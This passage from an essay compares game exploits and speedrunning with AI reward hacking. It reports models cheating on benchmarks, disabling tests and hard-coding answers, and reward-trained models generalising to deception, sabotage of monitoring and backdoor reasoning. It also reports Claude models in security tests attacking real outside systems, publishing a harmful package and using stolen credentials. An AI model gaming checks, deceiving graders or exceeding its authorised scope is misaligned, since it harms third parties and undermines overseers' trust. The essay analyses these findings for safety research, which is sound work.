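Rogero also collects rates from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report having done so.

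These figures probably overstate how often people encounter cheating in everyday use, because they come mostly from hard tests on which an honest attempt often fails. The research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and rated the cheating in nearly 2 per cent of them as flagrant or highly consequential. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Some benchmarks show a rise and one shows a fall, so a high rate on a particular test is weak evidence of a trend across the field.

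### How cheating spread to other behaviour

Exploiting games doesn't seem to make players dishonest in the rest of their lives. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of whether learning to reward-hack would change how a language model behaved elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that Anthropic had used in developing Claude.

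The Decoder reports that the model unsurprisingly learned to cheat, but also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined wrongdoers. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that misbehaviour rose sharply on all of Anthropic's tests when the model learned to hack. Nobody had trained it to misbehave in these other ways, which according to Rogero included deception, disrupting the systems that monitored it and sabotaging safety research.

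According to the IBTimes UK headline, the model hid dangerous intent 70 per cent of the time. That figure presumably applies to particular test questions, not to everything the model did.

CyberScoop, a computer security news site, describes one test in which the model considered an offer to build a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. The model reasoned that it was probably in training and that its graders would punish it for accepting. It also reasoned that declining "might mean missing an opportunity to remove my safety constraints", but concluded that the risk of getting caught was too high. Declining was the right choice, but the model's reason for it would not apply if nobody were monitoring it.

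Anthropic tried to correct the model with further training on human judgements of its answers. Rogero writes that this removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A company that tested the model only by chatting with it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

The experiment shows what else may change once a model starts to cheat, but not how often models would start unaided, because the model was told how to cheat at the outset. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication with a simpler, publicly available training task. Reward hacking again increased misbehaviour on other tests, averaged over four or five training runs in each condition.

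### Giving permission in training

Anthropic found that learning to reward hack had much less effect on a model's other behaviour if researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Strict instructions against hacking made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder.

Forbidding cheating can make matters worse because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. Suppose the model cheats successfully in 30 attempts out of 100. If its instructions forbid cheating, all 30 are examples of disobedience that scored well, and training strengthens disobedience along with the particular trick. If its instructions allow cheating, the same 30 attempts, with the same code and scores, are examples of doing something permitted.

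People do something similar in party games such as Mafia, where some players secretly play criminals and lie about it to everyone else until the others catch them or lose. Their friends don't conclude that they are liars, and the players don't start deceiving their families afterwards. Everyone agreed to the lies before the game began, so telling them breaks no trust, whereas lying to the same friends about money would.

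The comparison with Mafia is imperfect because its players want lying to be part of the game, whereas a company that tells a model it may cheat on a programming task still wants working code. The company is more like a parent who lets a child put the toys on the bed so that the child won't get used to defying instructions. One evening of a party game is also unlikely to change a player's character, while reinforcement learning changes the model with every round of attempts.

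Permission doesn't stop the model from cheating, and it isn't meant to. Rogero mentions an advantage: developers can still see where their training tasks can be exploited and fix them. In the replication in *Shallow Beliefs*, permission reduced the spread of misbehaviour, and so did training on tasks that were hard to exploit.

The same study tested whether a general belief could replace explicit permission. The researchers trained models on artificial documents, apparently to convince them that reward hacking was acceptable. Tests suggested that the models had adopted the belief, but learning to hack still made them misbehave elsewhere. Explicit permission in the prompt still worked on these models. Similar documents could affect what a model learned when they created a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. Perhaps the models had already learned from ordinary text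 that cheating goes with other misconduct, and the documents were too weak to undo this.

A more serious objection is that permission may hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in place but confine it to certain contexts. A model that cheats only when a prompt permits it might behave well in an ordinary test, then misbehave when a user happens to write a similar prompt. Rogero cites this work as evidence of gaps in the method and adds that nobody understands well why the method works. Anthropic recommends it only as one of several protections.

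CyberScoop reports that Anthropic nevertheless planned to stop treating reward hacking as strictly unethical in future training. That seems reasonable if the alternative is to forbid cheating and then reward it by accident. Tasks that can't be cheated on would be better still, but AI developers, like game developers, can fix only the loopholes they find.

### When the simulation was real

Permission to attack a system in an exercise depends on the system being part of the exercise. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this condition was not met. Claude models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret text. The testers told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had access to the real internet by mistake, and they broke into outside organisations'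 systems.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. While doing this, it repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated.

In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind, and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to all evidence about models' knowledge that comes from their written reasoning.

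Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received, without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79 per cent of the results as real. During the incident, the original had clearly done so for the results of only about 1 per cent of its actions. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since the original had spent hours working in what the testers had called a simulation, which could have affected how it interpreted the results.

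Anthropic got stronger evidence by editing the record of the incident. It went back to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, added signs that the system was real, and let the model continue from there. With the added signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of attempts, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it went on acting outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of attempts, with or without the signs. That rate should have fallen if the main cause had been a mistaken belief that the system wasn't real.

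Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped the model. After Anthropic added this line, the model never published the package by its original route, though it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 per cent of attempts. It may therefore have been willing to stop if it knew the machine was live, but not if it only strongly suspected so.

Its answers were also inconsistent. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note. When it had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent of cases.

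Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested its surroundings, wrongly decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode.

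Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to tell from the test whether they would have been more careful on the real internet.

### Where the game ends

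Speedrunners rarely face this problem. A runner can corrupt a console's memory with a few button presses, but the damage stays inside the console, and the category's rules state what the runner may do. Suits's lusory attitude requires knowing that one is playing, and a person holding a controller has little reason to doubt it. The models in Anthropic's tests used the same kinds of commands on the fictional company's computer as on real ones, and the testers had not specified which systems the models could attack.

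Clearer rules would have helped. At points where Mythos 5 was about to do harm, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time, apparently because it gave more weight to its own recent activity than to the instruction. Players can get carried away too, but a speedrunner doesn't need frequent reminders that the leaderboard's rules still apply.

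The incidents suggest that calling something a game or a simulation is not enough to make rule-breaking safe. Players get permission from the people their actions could affect. The organisations that Claude attacked had not agreed to anything, and the attacks would have harmed them just as much if the model had sincerely believed they were imaginary. The players Backus interviewed made a similar distinction between speedruns and matches against other people.

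The evidence does not show that permission to cheat in training made these models reckless. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in some training records but did not become more common during training. Opus 4.7's error was different, since it did not mistake the real company for an imaginary one. Anthropic also did not compare the models with people in the same position, so nobody knows how many human security testers would have stopped sooner.

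Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also thinks a model should behave well when such barriers fail. Players on a games console have this isolation automatically, and few of them ever have to show how they would behave without it.

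## Do players understand reward hacking from the inside?

Someone who has spent an evening running into a wall in Morrowind to raise their Athletics skill may feel that they know exactly what happened to the boat in CoastRunners. That feeling rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Players sometimes pursue a goal that the game counts but that departs from what its designers intended.
2. Doing so has a recognisable character. The better number pulls at the player, and intended play comes to look like an obstacle.
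3. AI systems that reward-hack are in a relevantly similar condition.
4. Someone who has been in a similar condition understands it.

If all four are true, players who have exploited games understand reward hacking from the inside. Most of the difficulty is in defining "relevantly similar" and "understands".

### Whose goal is the player gaming?

Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners are playing a new game of their own, and if so, they may not be gaming anything. He compares the original game's designers to an author who expects people to read a book's chapters in order. A reader who skips around may get a different meaning from the book but breaks no rule. Likewise, Hemmingsen considers it "simply irrelevant" to speedrunners whether the programmers would call a glitch cheating.

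In any%, the runners wrote the objective themselves, and a glitch that gets them to the end sooner gives them what they wanted, so using it isn't specification gaming. But they could still game their own rules. Suppose a 100% category relies on the game's displayed completion percentage, and someone finds a glitch that sets the display to 100 at the start. A run that used the glitch would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose, and the other runners would be in the position OpenAI was in with its boat.

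The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) that the boat wasn't gaming anything either. Arcade games often separate the score from progress on purpose, to give experts a second challenge once finishing the game bores them. In Touhou, a series of shooting games, players earn points for "grazing", which means very nearly dying. A beginner trying to finish the game should stay well away from danger. On this view, OpenAI asked for something like a speedrun of the score, and the boat "did the job to spec".

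This gave OpenAI good reason to be less surprised. But speedrunners agree among themselves to replace the designers' goal, whereas OpenAI chose the score because it expected a high score to go with a good race. A lap of the lagoon that fails a test of racing could still be a legitimate record in a high-score contest.

Min-maxers fit the first premise better because they haven't replaced their original goal. A Civilization player who founds fifty cities still wants to enjoy the evening. Unlike with AI, the same person sets the target, pursues it and bears any loss of enjoyment. A min-maxer can notice that loss by getting bored, whereas the boat's training included no signal that OpenAI was disappointed.

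### The pull of the number

Johnson's players who could not stop are evidence for the second premise, and readers of his Game Developer column supplied more. One reader described a trick in Ultima VII, a role-playing game from the 1990s. The player left spikes in the path of a patrolling guard, killed him with one blow while a nearby farmer wasn't looking, and took his chainmail. A new guard appeared whenever the player walked three screens away and came back. The player equipped a whole party this way, with small pangs of guilt, before realising that "I was hurting myself more than anything".

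Another reader listed more than twenty flaws in Dark Sun: Shattered Lands, a role-playing game from 1993. The reader calculated that a player could combine several of them to get a new character to the highest level in two rounds of combat, instead of the usual 10 to 20 hours of play. Anyone who knows this may well come to see those hours as a delay.

Frank Lantz designed Universal Paperclips, a game in which the player plays as an AI whose purpose is to make paperclips. He told Vice that people who get pulled into an addictive game feel for themselves how an arbitrary goal can take them over completely.

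But some players who exploit games, such as threecreepio's team and many of the power gamers in EverQuest, seem to be enjoying a puzzle rather than acting compulsively. Compulsion also occurs without any exploit, as when someone stays up to collect every item in a game exactly as the designers hoped. Finding a gap in the rules and feeling compelled to raise a number are therefore separate experiences, and a player may know a lot about one and little about the other.

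### What reward does to a learning agent

People often describe reward-hacking systems as wanting reward, which makes them sound like players chasing a score. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022. It concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of training methods that adjust an agent's policy directly. In the simplest of them, each action changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

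Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, and the ∇ term is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a boat reaches a fork and turns into a lagoon 10 per cent of the time. A single number, θ, controls this probability through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ starts at about −2.2. On one attempt the boat turns in and earns 30 points, when the average is 20. The ∇ term is 1 − p, or 0.9. If α is 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.9, and the boat will now turn in about 21 per cent of the time. The reward has made the turn more likely, but the calculation doesn't require the boat to represent points or want them.

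Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. These are mostly about the friends and the nearby pizza shop, and seldom about reward. Similarly, a person might press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training makes the robot better at noticing and picking up rubbish. If it later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to press the button itself. Doing so would only train it to press buttons, and a robot that had come to care about rubbish would foresee that less rubbish would then reach the bin.

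Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that mainly aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent may learn to seek red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to run to the right because it was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level.

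If Turner is right, removing the points for hitting the targets would reveal a difference between the boat and a person circling for points. The person would soon leave the lagoon. The boat, with no further training, would keep circling unless it had learned to respond to the score on the screen.

The argument doesn't apply to every kind of program. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, notes that the writer gwern disagreed with him, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest exceptions are programs that plan by searching possible futures and picking the one with the most predicted reward, because they change course as soon as their predictions change. Turner accepts that a pure reward maximiser is possible in theory, and suggests that what matters is how much of a system's computation is search while it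 acts. Murphy's Nintendo program worked mostly by such a search, so when it paused Tetris for ever, it resembled a calculating player more than the boat did.

Some players may also be more like the boat than they realise. If a person keeps running into a wall in Morrowind after they have stopped caring about Athletics, past rewards have left them with a habit they no longer have a reason for. Turner's account would fit this person well. But people are often poor judges of where their habits came from, so the players who most resemble the boat may be unable to explain its behaviour well.

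### Systems that reason about their score

In 2022 Turner also argued that a system would have no concept of reward early in its training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about reward. In a follow-up essay, he withdraws this argument because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to pursue reward for its own sake.

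Turner doesn't think the reward hacking seen so far shows this, however. A model that writes a test's expected answers directly into its program has found an unintended way to do the task, but it hasn't tried to take control of the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence against a strong general desire for reward in that model, though later models have had much more reinforcement learning.

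A model's written reasoning can't establish what the model is trying to achieve. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may simply mean doing well. It may also be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or want reward as a means to something else. It is the kind of system Turner was arguing about only if it values reward for its own sake. Some reasoning is even harder to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that wrote at length about what its testers would want it to think they wanted, in passages that could be read in almost any way.

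Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what a model believed and watching what it did. Theirs is the experiment mentioned earlier in which o3 sided with the grader. They trained two copies of a model on artificial documents about a trivial choice in programming, between list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop) and ordinary for-loops. One copy learned that graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leaders prefer for-loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

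grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when graders favour them) − (rate when graders favour for-loops).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero, and one that follows the leaders has a negative gap. The authorities have to conflict, because a model that had learned only what graders like might infer that users like it too.

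The gap grew during o3's reinforcement learning, in versions without safety training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap stayed near zero. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in an honesty test that required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Whether the later version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded. To check the measure, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

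These results make the third premise more plausible for some language models than for the boat. The later versions of o3 adjusted their behaviour to their beliefs about grading, much as a speedrunner plans a different route after learning that a category's rules have changed. In another test, a late version was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

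Models also have habits that don't respond to evidence. nostalgebraist calls these "reward-instilled reflexes" and contrasts them with flexible pursuit of reward. Claude Fable 5, for example, can explain accurately why one of its stylistic habits annoys a particular user, and then repeat it. If it were trying to please that user, or a grader who cared about the user, it should have stopped. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a motivation to score well, so one model may both have these reflexes and pursue reward flexibly.

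nostalgebraist also reports something that resembles the pull of the number. When he gives Claude models a score to raise, they find solutions that exploit it and ignore everything else he might care about. When he gives them the same criteria as written guidance, with no score, their solutions are much closer to what he wants. He calls this anecdotal, but anyone with access to a model could test it. The Fitbit wearers in Nguyen's paper also lost sight of other things once a number was available, though this is a likeness in behaviour and tells us nothing about whether the models feel any pull.

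His explanation is that models behave differently when a task looks as if it will be graded. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract hidden tests or source code during METR's evaluations, but nostalgebraist has not seen it cheat in his own software work. Several readers disagreed. One thought the real cause was long runs without supervision. This reader had left a model working on a few hundred tests and returned to find that it had disabled 15 of them and written the answers to 10 others into the code.

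A school exam may be a closer human parallel than a game. When nostalgebraist was 16, his history teacher tended to make the correct option in multiple-choice questions much longer than the others, and he used this when he didn't know the answer. Like the models, he had a task, a grader and an incentive to satisfy the grader without doing the task as intended. He also had no agreement allowing this, whereas speedrunners agree to allow glitches.

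### Predicting, explaining and knowing what it is like

Even if players and some AI systems are in similar conditions, it isn't obvious what players learn about those systems. They might be better at predicting what a system will do, explaining why it does it, or knowing what it is like to be that system.

Playing games probably helps people most with predicting reward hacking. One reader of nostalgebraist's post said he couldn't tell in advance whether a game's tool-assisted record would rely on a memory fault or a badly built wall, but could say it was unlikely to resemble very good ordinary play. Players also learn where to look for exploits. Someone who has farmed a respawning enemy, for example, would want to know whether the targets in the CoastRunners lagoon respawn.

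Experience with exploits helps a person guess what the highest-scoring behaviour looks like, but not whether training will find it. A speedrunner might expect a learning agent to discover a trick that requires 12 exact frames of input, but an agent that starts by acting randomly would almost certainly miss it. Prior knowledge can also mislead people, as it did the players who went straight to the princess and missed the hidden rewards.

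The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman defended simulation theory, the idea that people often understand others by using their own minds as a model. To work out how a friend will react to missing a train, a person imagines missing it, notices what they would feel and decide, and attributes the same reaction to the friend. This works only if the two minds are similar enough and the person can set aside anything they know that the friend doesn't.

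A player who imagines being the boat might start from a wish for points, notice the lagoon and decide to stay there. This correctly predicts what the boat does but not why, because its training didn't involve noticing an opportunity and deciding to take it. The error matters when somebody tries to fix the problem. A person who stops seeing the score may lose interest in raising it, but hiding the score from an agent does nothing if the training program still uses it to adjust the policy.

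The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more modest use of such language. People can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, without settling what goes on inside it. In that sense, it is reasonable to say the boat wants points. But the description is useful only as long as it predicts what the boat does, and it would fail if the targets stopped giving points and the boat kept circling.

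Whether players know what it is like to be a reward-hacking system is much more doubtful. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel observed that by imagining himself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic, he would learn what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel took for granted that bats have experiences. There is little reason to think that the boat had any, and whether language models do is disputed. If a system has no experiences, a player's memory of the pull can't be knowledge of what the system feels.

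The sense of recognition isn't good evidence either, because people feel it so easily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters with motives. People can easily see obsession in a burning boat that circles the same lagoon, and even more easily in a language model. One reader of nostalgebraist's post had watched Claude Sonnet 5 fail for hours to repair a computer's hard drive, and wrote that it seemed desperate and "you could almost see it sweat".

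Rejecting every comparison with people can also be a mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word "anthropodenial" for scientists' refusal to see human-like traits in animals. But he could appeal to common ancestry, which makes it likely that similar behaviour in apes and humans has similar causes. A language model writes like a desperate person at least partly because it learned from human writing, so the similarity is weaker evidence of a shared cause.

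Players can learn something useful about reward hacking from their own experience, even if they are nothing like an AI system. Someone who raises Athletics in Morrowind by running into a wall doesn't feel that they are betraying the game's designers. They are doing what works, and they defeat the purpose of the rule without any ill will towards whoever wrote it. This experience can correct the assumption that an AI system must be malicious to game its objective.

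### Do designers and referees understand it better?

A game designer may have more relevant experience than a player, because designers are in the same position as people who train AI systems. Both write rules, give them to someone or something that searches hard for a high score, and then discover what they left out. nostalgebraist complains that calling this "reward hacking" blames the system for the mistakes of whoever wrote the reward, "hating the player, instead of the game". He compares it to using a standard method to find where a function equals zero, then blaming the method because you dislike the answer, even though any other method that worked would have given the same one.

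A common mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a reward function often mixes what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. In NetHack, for example, killing monsters helps a player survive long enough to fetch the amulet, but it also earns points. A player who noticed this could kill monsters just for the points. A designer who wanted players to fetch the amulet would have to work out which parts of the score mattered in themselves, and AI developers have to do the same with a reward function.

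Designers often overlook unintended uses of their own rules, though, as Johnson admits. Because they know what a rule is for, they tend to see it working as intended. Players have no attachment to the rule, so they can see what else it allows.

A Dungeon Master, who referees the game, has to decide whether a trick breaks the spirit of the rules, often while the player argues that it doesn't. People who grade language models' answers have a similar job. Refereeing probably teaches people how much reasonable people disagree about intentions, but a referee learns only about the tricks that players try openly.

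Some people have been both players and designers of a game. *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, an essay on cricket and Goodhart's law, describes how top chess players memorise openings so thoroughly that a game may be more than twenty moves old before anyone plays something new. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion who knew this problem as a player, tried to solve it by designing a version of chess in which the pieces start in random positions. His version is popular but has not replaced ordinary chess, perhaps because players had spent years learning the openings that it made useless.

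### Evidence and a possible test

Most of the direct evidence that play teaches people about reward hacking is testimony. Lantz makes the claim about addictive games. *The natural state is Goodhart*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly claims that, in life generally, anyone who tries to raise a metric without giving it their full attention can experience misalignment in their own brain. Neither shows that the experience improves anyone's judgement about AI.

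nostalgebraist's case is more specific, since he thinks that anyone familiar with arcade scores or speedruns would have expected the boat to behave as it did. But he was writing ten years after OpenAI published the result, and, as one of his readers objected, many more things seem obvious in hindsight than in advance. He also wondered jokingly whether Clark and Amodei had ever played a video game. Another reader replied with a press report that Amodei plays Final Fantasy VII Remake with his sister on most Sunday nights. The report doesn't show what he played before 2016, and this game is a story with little emphasis on score. Still, playing video games is evidently not enough to guarantee the insight, and the kind of game may matter.

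In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people who know little about AI to one of four groups. The first would play a game with a useful exploit, and the second would play the same game without the exploit. The third would write the scoring rules for a simple game and watch other people exploit them. The fourth would spend the same amount of time reading about cases such as CoastRunners.

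Everyone would then predict what learning agents did in tasks they hadn't seen. Some agents should have behaved as intended, because otherwise a person could score well by always predicting a hack. Others should have missed an exploit that a person would find, or learned something odd, like the agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin. The researchers could test explanation by asking which changes, such as hiding the score or removing the reward, would alter an agent's behaviour. Finally, each person would write a reward for a new task, and the researchers would train an agent on it and measure how well the agent did what the person wanted.

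Each group would need about 140 people to give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of one point between two groups on a 20-question test, if scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. Researchers would also need to follow the experiment with a study of experienced players, because an hour with an exploit gives people far less experience than years of speedrunning. That study would be harder to interpret, since many glitch hunters have learned a lot about programming, which might explain their answers better than play does.

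If the argument for players is right, people who used the exploit should do better than both those who played without it and those who only read about such cases. If the exploit users beat the readers at predicting hacks but still thought that hiding the score would stop the agent, they would have learned from play what to expect but not why it happens. If the people who wrote scoring rules produced the best rewards for the new task, AI developers would have more to learn from game designers than from players.
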